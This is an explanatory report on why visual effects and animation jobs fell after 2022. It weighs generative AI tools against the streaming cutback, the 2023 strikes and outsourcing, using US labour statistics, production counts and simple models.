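# Generative AI and jobs in visual effects and animation since 2023

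## Who makes visual effects and animation, and what decides how many are hired

Visual effects (VFX) are images that artists make or alter by computer and combine with filmed footage, such as a dragon or a street with its modern shopfronts removed. Animators create the whole moving picture by drawing each frame, moving puppets slightly between photographs, or posing computer models. The two trades share much of their software and some of their workers. In autumn 2023, the UK Screen Alliance, the trade body for British effects and post-production companies, told a parliamentary committee that effects appear in more than 80% of a typical blockbuster and are the largest item in its budget.

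Many visual effects and animation workers have lost their jobs since late 2022. AI may be one cause, since image and video generators became usable in the same years. Hollywood also ordered fewer films and series, its writers and actors went on strike in 2023, and work kept moving to places with lower wages or larger subsidies. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how the work is made, who pays for it, and on what terms artists are hired.

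### The production line

The British training body ScreenSkills, in its *VFX industry career map* (2025), describes 29 jobs, and its *Animation industry career map* (2025) does the same for animation. The main ones, roughly in the order of the work:

1. Concept artists draw the first pictures of characters, creatures and places, and everyone further along works from those pictures.
2. Storyboard artists turn the script into drawn panels that fix the action and the camera angles. (On effects films, a "previs" artist makes rough moving versions of the scenes.)
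3. Modellers build the characters and objects in 3D.
4. Riggers put a digital skeleton inside each model, so that it can move like a puppet.
5. Animators move the puppet so that it seems alive.
6. Lighting artists place virtual lamps in the scene, and on effects films match them to the light on the real set.
7. Roto artists trace around people and objects in filmed footage and cut them out, which is called rotoscoping. Prep artists do the clean-up: they erase dust, scratches, microphones and electricity pylons.
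8. Compositors layer all of these pieces into the finished frame.

Rotoscoping and clean-up require filmed footage, so animated films mostly don't use them. ScreenSkills lists both as entry-level jobs in effects, along with modelling, while compositors, animators and lighting artists usually come in with experience. The artists work with programmers, technical directors (who write the code that controls how water or fur moves), and the producers and coordinators who manage the schedule.

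### How producers buy the work

Few visual effects and animation workers work for the company making the film. The crew union IATSE (2023) divides effects workers into a client side and a vendor side. Client-side workers are employed directly by the production to plan the effects and choose vendors. Vendor-side workers are the artists and managers at the hundreds of studios that compete for the orders.

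Mark Russell, an effects supervisor whose credits include *The Wolf of Wall Street*, described to the animation trade site Cartoon Brew how productions buy visual effects. The production's own team first reads the script and lists every shot that might need an effect. It then sends vendors a bid package containing script pages, storyboards or previs, and a breakdown of the expected shots, often sorted into easy, medium and hard. Each vendor estimates the artist hours for every task in every shot and uses the total to set a price. The production considers the price, the vendor's record and the tax credits available in the vendor's location, then signs a contract with the winner. Russell had never worked on a project that ended up exactly as bid. Once the footage arrives, the two sides negotiate over differences between the shots in the bid and the actual shots.

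A vendor studio estimates the hours per shot before work starts, and its profit depends on that estimate.

Effects vendors are usually paid a fixed price, either per shot or, increasingly by 2023, for the whole job. The Visual Effects Society, in *The State of the Global Visual Effects Industry 2013* (2013), traced this practice to the early 1980s, when effects techniques were few and directors expected less. Executives told the society that a fixed price can still support a reasonable margin if the work is predictable and there is enough of it to average across. Problems arise when a director changes a shot and nobody pays for the change. Vendors can in principle charge extra, but many feared losing the next job, and the society heard of productions that had pulled work from vendors that complained. One client disagreed and blamed vendors for failing to enforce clear contracts. A buyer quoted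 in VFX Voice's *Catching a Ride on the VFX Vendor Go Round* gives the fear some basis, listing "Did we get change-ordered to death?" among the questions to ask about a vendor.

Vendors put up with this because many of them compete for few customers. In 2013 six Hollywood studios placed most of the orders. Curtin (2018), in *VFX Labor Unrest Points to Broader Trends in Hollywood*, counts more than 500 firms competing for contracts and puts profit margins at 3 to 5 per cent. Software and hardware have become cheap, so wages are a vendor's main expense and the main one it can cut. Some vendors also take jobs at a loss to keep their staff busy, and clients then expect the same low price next time.

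Curtin's account of Rhythm & Hues, the Los Angeles studio behind most of the effects in *Life of Pi*, shows how little slack effects studios have. The company had been earning roughly $90 million a year from two film studios. In 2012 both cut back on effects-heavy films, and its revenue from studio films fell to $18 million. The loss of orders, not automation, led the company to file for bankruptcy and announce that it was laying off 254 people, almost a third of its staff, ten days before *Life of Pi* won the visual effects prize at the 2013 Academy Awards.

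### Hiring by the project

Vendors once knew their workload six to twelve months ahead. By 2013, the Visual Effects Society reported, they rarely knew it more than three months ahead. A company with so little notice hires for its current projects. IATSE found that some vendor artists are long-standing employees, while others work for a few months and leave when the show is finished. Client-side workers can generally expect weeks or months of unemployment every year.

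This makes job losses hard to see. Nobody has laid off an artist whose contract runs out in March and whose next contract never comes; there is no redundancy notice and no announcement, but the artist is out of work all the same. When Covid stopped filming in 2020, British effects and post-production companies shed 23% of their workforce, partly through redundancy and partly by letting fixed-term contracts lapse, according to the UK Screen Alliance. The gaps can be long, too. The Film and TV Charity's *Money Matters 2*, a survey of more than 2,000 people in October 2025, found 22% of respondents out of work after working fewer than three months in the previous year, with an average of seven months between jobs. (That covers everyone behind the scenes in British film, television and cinema, so the figure for effects artists alone could be better or worse.)

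In the United States, 63% of special effects artists and animators were formally self-employed in 2025, and 10% were employees in the film and video industry, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Special Effects Artists and Animators*. The bureau's definition of the occupation, given in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, also includes people who make computer games, music videos and commercials, so the self-employed share among film effects artists could be higher or lower than 63%.

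Few film and television effects workers in Britain are freelance, but many have short contracts. *The UK's VFX Workforce*, a page from the industry's trade body, lists 2% as freelance, 43% as permanent and 54% as fixed-term, apparently from a 2017 survey. It also shows that 38% had contracts of a year or less. Those artists are taxed as employees but live from project to project much as freelancers do. At effects studios that serve advertisers, by contrast, 85% of staff are permanent. Animation relies more on freelancers, who make up half of the British workforce by ScreenSkills' estimate. In the Dublin Inquirer article *Short-term contracts and low pay are making careers in animation unsustainable*, a union coordinator in Ireland says "it's extremely rare to be permanent".

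A count of payroll jobs includes most British effects artists but leaves out most Americans in the occupation, so falls in the two countries' payroll figures can't be compared directly.

### Generative AI and the machine learning that came before it

Machine learning programs pick up patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Effects studios relied on them well before 2022. *The Limits of Disruption*, by Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, lists the older uses: removing speckle from computer-rendered images (denoising), rotoscoping, erasing objects and enlarging pictures. These tools mostly clean, cut or sharpen existing images.

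Generative AI is the branch of machine learning that produces new images, video, 3D shapes, sound or text from a prompt or example. It is not clearly separate from older editing tools. Photoshop's generative tool, for instance, erases objects as earlier tools did, but it fills the gap with a generated background.

Image generators reached the public in 2022. OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a waiting list in April, Midjourney began its open trial in July, and Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, followed in August. Video generators came later. The start-up Runway opened its Gen-2 model to the public in mid-2023, and OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024 and released it that December. The UK Screen Alliance's evidence from autumn 2023 likewise describes Photoshop's generative editing of still images as a working product, and the equivalent for moving images as test software that Adobe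 had recently previewed. Effects jobs that disappeared in early 2023 were therefore lost before anyone outside a few test programmes could use a video generator, though employers could already have been counting on one.

People in the industry tend to use "AI" for both generative AI and other machine learning. In VFX Voice's *Entering 2026, VFX/Animation Industry Balances Uncertainty and Opportunity* (2026), Rob Hifle of the studio Lux Aeterna credits machine learning with cheaper clean-up and rotoscoping, and Neishaw Ali of Spin VFX says Midjourney and Adobe Firefly can produce visual concepts in minutes, which nobody could do before 2022. Hifle's savings may owe as much to tools that were improving anyway, so they should not all be credited to generative AI.

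### Orders, hours and location

The causes become easier to compare with a small piece of bookkeeping. For any place, say Los Angeles or London,

$$L = W \times h \times s$$

where $L$ is the hours of effects and animation work done there, $W$ is the amount of work that producers order (count it in shots), $h$ is the hours per shot, and $s$ is the share of those hours done locally. This is true by definition, so it can't explain anything by itself. What it does is force every proposed cause to act somewhere.

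Cancelled series and strikes affect $W$, tax credits and outsourcing affect $s$, and AI most directly affects $h$. On *Life of Pi*, according to Curtin, 53% of the 500-odd artists were in Los Angeles, 37% in Hyderabad and Mumbai, 7% in Kuala Lumpur and 3% in Vancouver, so $s$ for Los Angeles was about 0.53 (counting artists instead of hours).

Because the terms multiply, their percentage losses can't simply be added. In an invented example, orders fall by 20%, hours per shot by 10%, and the local share by 10%, from 50% to 45%. Local hours then fall to $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.648$ of their previous level, a drop of about 35% rather than the 40% given by adding the three losses. Logarithms turn the product into a sum and allow a fair split of the drop, with orders accounting for about half, and hours per shot and location for about a quarter each.

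Besides lowering $h$, AI may increase orders by making effects cheaper. In 2023 the UK Screen Alliance expected AI to make effects affordable for a wider range of productions and the workforce to stay about the same size. Whether the workforce does stay the same size depends on how strongly orders respond to price. If $\varepsilon$ is the percentage rise in orders for each one per cent fall in price, and price falls in proportion to hours per shot, then $L$ varies as $h^{1-\varepsilon}$. If AI cuts hours per shot by 20%, local hours fall by about 11% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, stay the same when it is 1, and rise when it is above 1.

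The assumption about price is generous. On a job already bid at a fixed price, a vendor keeps the benefit of any hours it saves, and producers gain only when vendors undercut each other in the next round. Expectations can also have the opposite effect from the one the formula suggests. Mathieu Raynault, who founded the studio Raynault VFX, told VFX Voice that the expectation of AI savings alone could push studio heads towards tighter budgets. Artists would then lose work before the tools had saved any time.

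Hours per shot can also fall less than a test of a tool would suggest, because $h$ counts every version of the shot, not just the last. Govaere argues in *VFX Has Grown Up. The Business Model Has Not* that clients may ask for more versions if versions become cheaper, and under a fixed price the vendor carries the cost.

The effect on jobs also depends on whose hours are cut. In the decade before 2023, vendors sent much of the rotoscoping and similar preparatory work to India, and the UK Screen Alliance thought this would limit the loss of entry-level jobs in Britain. In another invented example, a shot needs 100 hours, of which 20 are preparatory work (2 in London) and 80 are other work (60 in London). A tool that halves the preparatory hours cuts $h$ by 10%, but London's hours fall only from 62 to 61. Nearly all the lost hours are in India, and London's share of the remaining work rises.

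The number of jobs also doesn't exactly follow the number of hours worked. In IATSE's survey, 39% of vendor-side workers reported hours that their employer had not paid for. Overtime rises before deadlines, so a studio with less work can cut overtime before it cuts staff. Effects work mostly comes after the shoot, so when filming stops, vendors still have months of shots to finish before the gap in their orders appears.

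## What the figures show on jobs and pay since 2022

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts special effects artists and animators as a separate occupation in its yearly survey of employers. It reported 29,940 of them on staff in May 2023 and 21,280 a year later. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives 19,970 for May 2025, a third fewer than two years earlier.

That count leaves out the self-employed, who make up most of the occupation, and includes artists who work on games and advertisements. It is still the closest thing to a head count of the trade.

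### Employees in the occupation

WageDex's *Special Effects Artists and Animators Salary*, which republishes Bureau of Labor Statistics data, has the yearly figures from before the pandemic. For comparison, the last column gives all jobs in film and video production, from a separate monthly count that the bureau published in *Picture this* (2026).

| May | Artists and animators employed | Their median pay | All jobs in film and video production |
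|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29,340 | $75,270 | 244,200 |
| 2020 | 26,460 | $77,700 | 135,800 |
| 2021 | 20,430 | $78,790 | 245,900 |
| 2022 | 35,990 | $98,950 | 283,300 |
| 2023 | 29,940 | $99,060 | 249,600 |
| 2024 | 21,280 | $99,800 | 223,800 |
| 2025 | 19,970 | $102,030 | 193,400 |

The size of the loss depends heavily on the starting year. Employment in May 2025 was 45% below 2022, 33% below 2023, 32% below 2019, and only 2% below 2021.

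The 2022 peak is hard to believe. The number of artists reportedly rose by 76% between May 2021 and May 2022, while film and video production as a whole grew by 15%. Median pay rose by 26% that year, after rising by 1 to 3% in each of the previous two. A hiring boom would not normally cause jumps this large, but a change in which studios answered the survey could. May 2023 is a safer starting point for comparisons, partly because the number of artists then was close to the 2019 level.

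For some of these figures, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a relative standard error, which is the typical sampling error as a percentage of the estimate. It was 9.5% in 2022, according to the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022*, and 5.8% in 2023. The 2023 error implies a true number between about 26,500 and 33,300 jobs, at 95% confidence. Even if the 2025 figure had a relative standard error of 10%, higher than in 2022, the loss since 2023 would still be roughly 5,000 to 15,000 jobs, so sampling error alone can't explain the fall. The drop of 1,310 between 2024 and 2025 is small enough that it could be sampling error.

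Employment of these artists fell much faster in film and video than in other industries. Film and video employed 16,700 of them in May 2022 and 12,280 in May 2023. For 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a rounded share of 12% of an occupation of 57,100 (including the self-employed), or about 6,900. That is about 44% fewer than a year earlier. Over the same period, the number employed in all other industries, mainly games, software and design, fell by about 18%.

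Film and video had 41% of the employed artists in 2023 and about 63% of the losses over the next year. The comparison mixes two of the bureau's tables, and rounding could put the 2024 number anywhere from 6,600 to 7,100. It also covers only one year, a short period for this survey. Artists at games companies can use the same image generators as artists at effects studios, so something specific to film probably explains much of the difference.

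### Why one year's figure is a poor guide to the next

The Bureau of Labor Statistics sends out questionnaires every May and November and builds each yearly estimate from six rounds of answers. The May 2025 estimate uses answers from November 2022 to May 2025. The May 2023 estimate used answers from November 2020 to May 2023, according to the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2024). These two estimates share two rounds. Estimates one year apart share four, so the 2024 and 2025 estimates are based largely on the same answers.

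The Bureau of Labor Statistics updates older survey answers using each employer's current total staff, which it takes from unemployment insurance records, according to its *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*. The share of those staff who are animators, accountants and so on still comes from the survey answers, some of them two and a half years old. For an employer that never answered, the bureau uses the mix of jobs at about ten similar employers that did.

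The survey registers closures and across-the-board layoffs quickly, but it is slow to show that a studio needs fewer artists for the same business, a change that AI might cause. If a studio with 500 staff, 300 of them artists, lays off half of everybody, the insurance records show the new total of 250 within months, and the estimate of its artists correctly falls to 150. If the studio instead keeps 500 staff but replaces 60 artists with 60 programmers, the total does not change, and the bureau goes on counting 300 artists until the studio answers a new questionnaire.

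The same survey's estimates for other film workers are noisy. It shows the number of employed actors rising 42%, from 38,800 in May 2024 to 55,000 in May 2025, while production jobs were falling. Over that year, employment fell 12% for camera operators and 11% for film editors, compared with 6% for effects artists and animators. The survey is too noisy to read much into that gap, but the latest year's figures don't show that effects artists and animators were hit unusually hard.

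The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges in its *Note to Reviewer* that the survey's three-year sample makes yearly comparison difficult, and describes a method it introduced with the May 2021 estimates partly to help with this. The California Employment Development Department, which handles the survey (OEWS) in that state, still warns in *OEWS Wages* that "the use of OEWS data for time series analysis is not encouraged". The two estimates that show a fall of a third over two years have only two survey rounds in common, and two years is about the shortest gap over which the data can support a comparison.

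### Adding the self-employed

The bureau's broader count, which includes self-employed people, was 57,100 in 2024. About 35,400 of them were self-employed, based on the bureau's rounded share of 62%. That leaves about 21,700 employees, close to the 21,280 in the employer survey.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the number of self-employed animators from a monthly household survey. According to its notes on method, it uses a conversion table to divide the survey answers among its detailed occupations. A change in the number of self-employed painters or illustrators could therefore affect the estimate for animators.

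The household survey also counts anyone who did at least an hour's paid work in the survey week, so a freelancer with one small job counts the same as one who is fully booked. When work dries up, freelancers' hours and income are likely to fall well before their number does. Some laid-off staff also set up on their own, which moves them from the employee count to the self-employed count without giving them any work.

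The bureau uses the broader number as the base for its ten-year projections. For 2024 to 2034, it projects that employment in the occupation will grow by 2%, from 57,100 to 58,000, compared with 3% for all occupations.

In that edition the bureau expected demand from games, films and phones to support employment, but added that AI "may dampen demand for this occupation" by producing some routine animation and effects. It did not estimate the size of that effect. This is a reasonable guess about the future, but it isn't evidence about the losses so far. The bureau projected a gain of 900 jobs over ten years, while the employer survey shows a loss of 1,310 in the first year. A drop that small could be noise. The bureau also expected about 5,000 openings a year, but most of those come from people who retire or change occupation, and a shrinking studio may not refill their posts.

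### Film and video production as a whole

Jobs of all kinds in film and video production peaked at 289,100 in October 2022 and had fallen 36% to 185,200 by February 2026. The February figure is preliminary and the monthly numbers fluctuate (January's was 200,200), but averaging the last three months still gives a fall of 34%.

Some of that loss reversed a boom that came after the pandemic began. Production employment stayed between 234,000 and 260,000 from 2016 until the pandemic, and was 244,800 in February 2020. Of the 103,900 jobs lost since the peak, about 44,000 had been added after February 2020. With the other 60,000 also gone, the industry is 24% smaller than it was before the pandemic.

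The monthly figures also allow some dating, which the yearly survey does not:

- Between October 2022 and January 2023 the industry lost 55,700 jobs, before the writers' strike began and before the public could use a video generator.
- It had regained about 18,000 of them by April 2023, then fell to 204,100 in October, during the strikes.
- By February 2024 it was back up to 232,800.
- Over the next two years it lost another 47,600, with no strike to explain the slide.

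The decline seems to have continued past February. Film and sound recording together lost 3,600 jobs in June 2026, according to *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* (Manfredi, 2026), while the American economy as a whole added 57,000.

These numbers cover the customers of effects studios better than the studios themselves. The American industry classification puts companies that specialise in post-production, including animation and special effects, in a separate class, so the production count leaves out many vendor studios. It includes animation studios that make their own films, along with the drivers, carpenters and accountants employed by other production companies.

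A wider index covers the whole film and video industry, including cinemas and the self-employed. It fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025, according to *Employment for Information*, a page on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data site. Payroll jobs in production and cinemas together fell by about 21% over the same years. Including the self-employed again makes the loss look smaller, and this index also counts each job however few hours it provides.

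Most of the early job losses were in California. Film and video jobs there, including cinemas, averaged 166,900 in 2022 and 126,500 in 2023, then barely changed in 2024, according to FRED's *All Employees*. Artists' jobs followed the same pattern, falling by about 6,050 nationally between May 2022 and May 2023 and by 5,650 in California. They fell from 14,410 to 10,340 in the Los Angeles area but rose from 1,070 to 1,570 in Georgia. State figures rest on smaller samples than the national figure, which was already doubtful for 2022, so Georgia's gain in particular may not be real.

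Los Angeles has kept losing entertainment jobs. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) reports that entertainment employment has fallen 36% since 2022, according to a county analysis. Otis College's yearly report on California's creative economy (2026) found that film, television and sound jobs in the county fell 10% in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

In the same Otis report, the number of creative professionals in California grew by 2.1% in 2025, which seems to contradict the figures above. The report's explanation is that studios and media companies are cutting support staff and keeping their creative core. That may be true of the creative economy as a whole, but the 2.1% is a forecast blended from several statistical models, and it covers designers, photographers, musicians and many others. It is weak evidence about animators, whose numbers fell in the direct survey of employers.

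### Pay

The median wage rose by 3.0%, from $99,060 in May 2023 to $102,030 in May 2025. Consumer prices rose by about 5.7% over the same period, so the purchasing power of the median wage fell by about 2.6%. The median for all American workers rose by 6.1%, roughly keeping up with prices.

Real pay fell by less than 3%, while a third of the jobs were lost. One possible reason pay fell so much less is that the people who left were paid less than the people who stayed. For example, a hypothetical studio has nine artists who earn $55,000, $60,000, $70,000, $80,000, $95,000, $110,000, $125,000, $140,000 and $160,000, so the median is $95,000. If the studio lets its two lowest-paid artists go and cuts everyone else's pay by 5%, the median rises by 10% to $104,500, even though everyone who stayed earns less.

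If the third of jobs that disappeared had been the lowest-paid third, and nobody else's pay had changed, the median would have risen to roughly $120,000. The actual median was far below that, so either the losses were spread over most of the pay range or the artists who stayed took large pay cuts.

Wages near the bottom give only a faint sign that junior artists lost their jobs first. The 25th-percentile wage rose 5.5%, from $71,570 in 2023 to $75,490 in 2025, according to *National Wages 27-1014.00* on O*NET OnLine, an official guide to occupations. The median rose less. But the 10th-percentile wage rose only 2.6%, and it should have risen faster if the lowest-paid artists had been cut first.

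Film and video paid its artists an average of $124,520 in 2023, while other industries paid about $99,000. Film's share of the jobs fell from 41% to about 32% in 2024, which alone should have cut the overall average from $109,630 to about $107,000. Instead, the average rose to $110,110 that year and $112,870 in 2025. Pay rises or the loss of junior artists could explain the increase, but the published figures don't separate the two.

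None of these figures measures what an artist actually earned in a year. The bureau converts hourly wages to annual ones by assuming 2,080 paid hours, a full-time year. An artist on the median wage of $49.06 an hour who worked for seven months and then found nothing would have earned about $59,500, but would count towards the median as earning $102,030. The bureau also leaves out overtime pay and everything that the self-employed earn. The wage data therefore do not show a fall in income caused by longer gaps between contracts, which is how much of the trade would experience a slump.

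### People who leave, and jobs abroad

Every count so far covers only people in work. These counts leave out artists who have gone a year without a contract, moved to other jobs such as teaching or selling houses, retired or emigrated. The bureau's occupational figures show how many fewer artists employers have, but not how many of those no longer employed as artists are still looking for effects work.

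The figures also can't show whether a lost job disappeared or moved elsewhere. If Los Angeles's share of the work shrinks, another place's share grows, perhaps Vancouver's or Mumbai's, whereas fewer orders or fewer hours per shot would cut jobs everywhere. Telling these apart requires job counts from the other large centres, which are hard to compare with the American count.

Britain, France and India follow the international industry classification, which groups effects studios with editing, subtitling and film-processing companies. Canada's post-production class is similar. These classes include a studio's receptionist but not an animator at a games company, so a 10% fall in one of them would not be comparable to a 10% fall in the American occupation. Quebec and British Columbia also need separate counts, because each province sets its own tax credit and a gain in one could hide a loss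 in the other in the Canadian total.

British payroll figures should be easier to interpret in one respect, because the count usually falls as soon as a contract lapses. But the trade body's breakdown of the British workforce is too old to measure job losses that began in late 2022.

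## Fewer films and series: the streaming cutback and the 2023 strikes

Several research companies count the films and series produced, which gives a rough measure of $W$, the amount of effects and animation work ordered. In most of these counts, series output peaked in 2021 or 2022 and has since fallen by a fifth to a third. The cutback began before writers and actors went on strike in 2023, and output did not return to its old level after the strikes ended.

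### Why orders rose, and why they fell

Streaming services compete for subscribers largely by releasing new series. Online services released four scripted series in 2010, according to Axios' *"Peak TV" reaches its end as scripted shows fall for first time* (2024). Over the next decade, Netflix and Amazon ordered hundreds, and older media companies responded with their own services, such as Disney+ and HBO Max. The television network FX counts new adult scripted series across American television and streaming. Its total was 493 in 2020, when the pandemic stopped filming, and 559 in 2021, according to Promax. It reached 600 in 2022, according to TheWrap's *Peak TV Is Over* (2024).

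A new series pays for itself only if it attracts subscribers or stops them from leaving. Suppose a series costs $60 million and a subscription costs $10 a month. To cover the cost, the service needs half a million people who would otherwise have left or never joined to subscribe for a full year. When half a dozen services do this at once, many of the new subscribers come from rivals, and every service has to keep spending to hold on to them.

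Otis College reported in 2025 that streaming services had run up billions of dollars in losses, and that subscriber growth alone would not cover production costs. Investors wanted profits, so companies cut their budgets. Disney spent $33 billion on content in its 2022 financial year and planned $24 billion for 2026, about half of it on sport, according to TheWrap's *Disney’s $24 Billion Content Spend in 2026 Will Be 50-50 Split*. Its finance chief, Hugh Johnston, said the company had pushed so hard for volume that quality suffered.

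Netflix also made fewer series, but losses did not force it to. Netflix (2026) reported an operating profit of 20.6% of revenue in 2023 and 29.5% in 2025. It cut its American-made series from 196 in 2022 to 137 in 2023 and 133 in 2025, according to the *2025 Year-End Film & TV Report* (2026) by Luminate, an entertainment data company. Perhaps Netflix no longer needed to outproduce its rivals because they were cutting back too.

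Streaming also accounts for only about half of the lost orders. The Desk (2026) reports figures from the research firm Ampere Analysis for all American television orders, including reality shows. Between 2022 and 2025, streaming orders fell by 466, from 1,144 to 678, and orders by traditional channels fell by 469, from 1,773 to 1,304. Cable and satellite channels, which had been losing subscribers since 2016, made most of the cuts among traditional channels.

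In January 2023, John Landgraf, chairman of the FX network, predicted that the number of series had peaked in 2022. He had called the peak too early before. This time the number did fall, to 516 in 2023, though partly because of the strikes that began in May.

### Counting what producers made

Research companies count a series at different moments. Ampere mostly counts orders. ProdPro, which tracks productions for suppliers and crews, counts a film or series when filming starts. Luminate mainly counts releases, which can come a year or more after filming. The table combines Luminate's 2025 report with its *2024 Year-End Film & TV Report* for episodes, and ProdPro's *2025 TV & Film Outlook Report* with its *2026 TV & Film Industry Outlook Report* (2026).

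| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-made TV seasons released (Luminate) | 1,695 | 1,353 | 1,266 | 1,122 |
| TV episodes released (Luminate) | 16,012 | 13,300 | 11,069 | not given |
| Original streaming films released in the US (Luminate) | 399 | 374 | 343 | 290 |
| Scripted live-action series starting filming (ProdPro) | 607 | 397 | 518 | 481 |
| Live-action films starting filming (ProdPro) | 706 | 600 | 695 | 829 |
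| Budgets of those series and films, $ billion (ProdPro) | 47.9 | 25.8 | 43.3 | 41.4 |

ProdPro's figures for 2022 and 2023 come from its earlier report. ProdPro has since revised its 2024 figures upwards by a few per cent, so small differences between years mean little. It counts productions worldwide that have budgets of at least $1 million and are either in English or commissioned by an American company. Luminate's episode count also includes some shows made in Britain and Canada.

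The rows give different figures for the fall, partly because they include different kinds of programme. Luminate's count of seasons fell by 34% between 2022 and 2025, but many of those seasons are reality shows, which buy few effects. Between 2022 and 2024, episodes of unscripted shows fell by 33% and episodes of drama by 20%. The film count makes demand for effects look stronger than it was. It rose by 17% between 2022 and 2025, but nearly all of the growth in 2025 was in films costing less than $40 million, and the number of more expensive films fell slightly. A drama made for $3 million may need only a few shots cleaned up.

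Budgets are probably the best guide to effects work. They fell by about 14% between 2022 and 2025 while consumer prices rose by about 10%, a real-terms fall of about 21%. That is close to the fall in drama episodes. From these counts, I estimate that $W$ for live-action effects is about a fifth below its 2022 level, though a few very expensive films take up a large share of the money, so the total can shift when one of them moves from one year to the next.

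Total spending by the big media companies is a much worse guide, because most of the recent growth has gone to content other than new films and series. Ampere expected the world's broadcasters and streamers to spend $255 billion on content in 2026, 2% more than in 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Forecast* (2026). Streamers account for $101 billion of that. Part of the growth comes from sports rights, and sports matches don't need compositors. ProdPro also found streamers moving money into sport, live programmes, podcasts and licensed shows. YouTube, which orders hardly any series, spent an estimated $32 billion in 2025, less than Comcast ($37 billion) but more than Disney ($28 billion), Amazon ($20 billion) or Netflix ($17 billion), according to KPMG figures reported by MediaPost.

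Orders may have stopped falling. ProdPro's budget total for the second half of 2025 was 3% above the same period of 2024. Rogers (2026), in *Schedule Shifts Soften May*, projected that scripted productions starting in the second quarter of 2026 would be 32% above the year before, though still 14% below 2022. (Rogers writes for Sohonet, which sells network services to studios, and the projection had already slipped a little since the month before.)

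These counts are mostly worldwide, and American production fell further. The Los Angeles Times (2024), using ProdPro's data, reported that American production in the second quarter of 2024 was about 40% below the same quarter of 2022, compared with about 20% worldwide. The extra American decline reflects a fall in $s$, the share of work done locally.

### Animated series

Animation also boomed, because animators could work from home when the pandemic stopped live-action filming, and streaming services needed new shows. Luminate counted 225 animated series ordered by American companies in 2021, according to Advanced Television's *30% of consumers uncomfortable with GenAI in animation* (2025). Streaming services ordered 150 of them, including 73 for Netflix, according to Animation Magazine's *New Luminate Report Highlights TV Animation Drop* (2025).

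Orders fell to 171 in 2024 and 71 in the first half of 2025. If the second half matched the first, the year's total would be 142, or 37% below the peak. Cineuropa's *Guy Bisson, d'Ampere Analysis, analyse le rapprochement de l'anime* (2025) reports a separate count by Ampere, in which orders fell 39% in North America but only 8% worldwide, because orders in Asia grew.

Children's series account for much of the loss. American companies ordered 152 seasons of children's animation in 2022 and 99 in 2023, according to C21Media's *US kids’ commissions decline, acquisitions on the up*. Luminate's *What’s Driving the Animated TV Series Falloff?* (2025) points to children leaving television for YouTube and games such as Roblox. Adult animation did better, with streaming services ordering more than 40 series a year since 2022.

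The number of animated cinema films followed a different pattern. Edmery (2025), in *Insights into Theatrical Distribution of Animation Films 2017-2024*, counted 189 animated films worldwide in 2022, 206 in 2023 and a provisional 172 in 2024. Animated films take years to make, so most of these began production before the cutback.

### How a gap in filming reaches a vendor

A vendor studio loses work long after a buyer cancels an order. In a hypothetical example, a streaming service turns down a series in October 2022. Had the series gone ahead, writing and preparation would have lasted until June 2023 and filming until November, and the vendor would have needed most of its artists from about September 2023 to the following spring. In October 2022, the vendor is still busy with shots for series that the service ordered during the boom.

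The strikes affected visual effects jobs after a shorter delay than the streaming cutback did. The Writers Guild of America struck from 2 May to 27 September 2023, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA from 14 July to 9 November. Most American scripted filming stopped when the actors walked out, and film crews lost their work at once, but effects artists still had footage to work on.

A simple model shows why the vendors' slump also lasts longer than the halt in filming. Suppose a strike stops filming for $S$ months. Artists start on each batch of footage $d$ months after the shoot and spread the work evenly over $m$ months, with $m$ longer than $S$. The vendor's workload begins to fall $d$ months after the strike starts. At its lowest, it is down by a fraction $S/m$, and it returns to normal $d+m$ months after the strike ends.

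If filming stops for four months from mid-July 2023, and a vendor starts work on each batch two months after it is filmed and spends eight months on it, the vendor's workload starts to fall in mid-September. It is down by half from mid-January to mid-May 2024 and recovers fully in mid-September, ten months after the actors return. The film crews and the vendor each lose four months' worth of work, but the vendor's loss is spread over twelve months instead of four.

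Filming returned to its old level only briefly, although the model assumes a lasting return. ProdPro found that budgets of productions starting in the first quarter of 2024 were 23% above the same quarter of 2022, because of projects that the strikes had delayed. In the next three quarters, budgets were 17%, 23% and 28% below 2022 levels. Some producers had hurried to film in the spring in case other unions went on strike that summer. Vendors would therefore have had somewhat more work in the middle of 2024, then less again into 2025.

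The number of employed artists fits such a delay. In May 2024 it was 29% lower than a year earlier, while jobs in film and video production were only 10% lower. But the occupational survey is too slow to show exactly when jobs fell, and orders cancelled in late 2022 would have left vendors short of work in the same months as the strikes. The delay also can't explain why the number of artists was even lower in May 2025, when the gap in work left by the strikes should have closed.

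### The animation that carried on

Animation needs no film set, and contracts that were not in dispute covered much of it. Most writers and artists at the big Hollywood animation studios belong to the Animation Guild, a branch of IATSE, and they kept working during the strikes because their contract ran until the summer of 2024. Actors could still record voices for television cartoons under a separate SAG-AFTRA agreement, but not for the big studios' animated films.

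The Writers Guild covers some adult comedies, including *The Simpsons* and *Family Guy*, and their writers stopped work during the strike. The animators on those shows could continue until the finished scripts ran out. Luminate found that the strikes also delayed some animated series.

Animation lost less working time to the 2023 strikes than live action did, yet American orders for animated series fell at least as steeply as orders for other television. Buyers' decisions to order less therefore seem to have done more lasting damage than the strikes. The comparison is rough, because children's move to YouTube hurt animation in particular.

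### Reading the monthly job figures against events

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly count of film and video production jobs gives the most precise timing for the decline. The industry lost 55,700 jobs between October 2022 and January 2023, 35,700 of them in January alone, though some came back by April. The three-month average, which fluctuates less, fell 13% before the writers' strike began, from about 281,000 jobs in August to October 2022 to about 243,500 in February to April 2023.

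Fear of a strike is unlikely to have caused that loss. Producers who expect a strike tend to film early, which would have raised employment in the spring of 2023. AI is an even less likely cause, because the image generators of the time could not replace drivers or carpenters. The end of the boom fits the timing much better. Otis College (2024) finds that Hollywood employment reached its post-pandemic high in August 2022, though it traces the industry's longer contraction to well before the pandemic.

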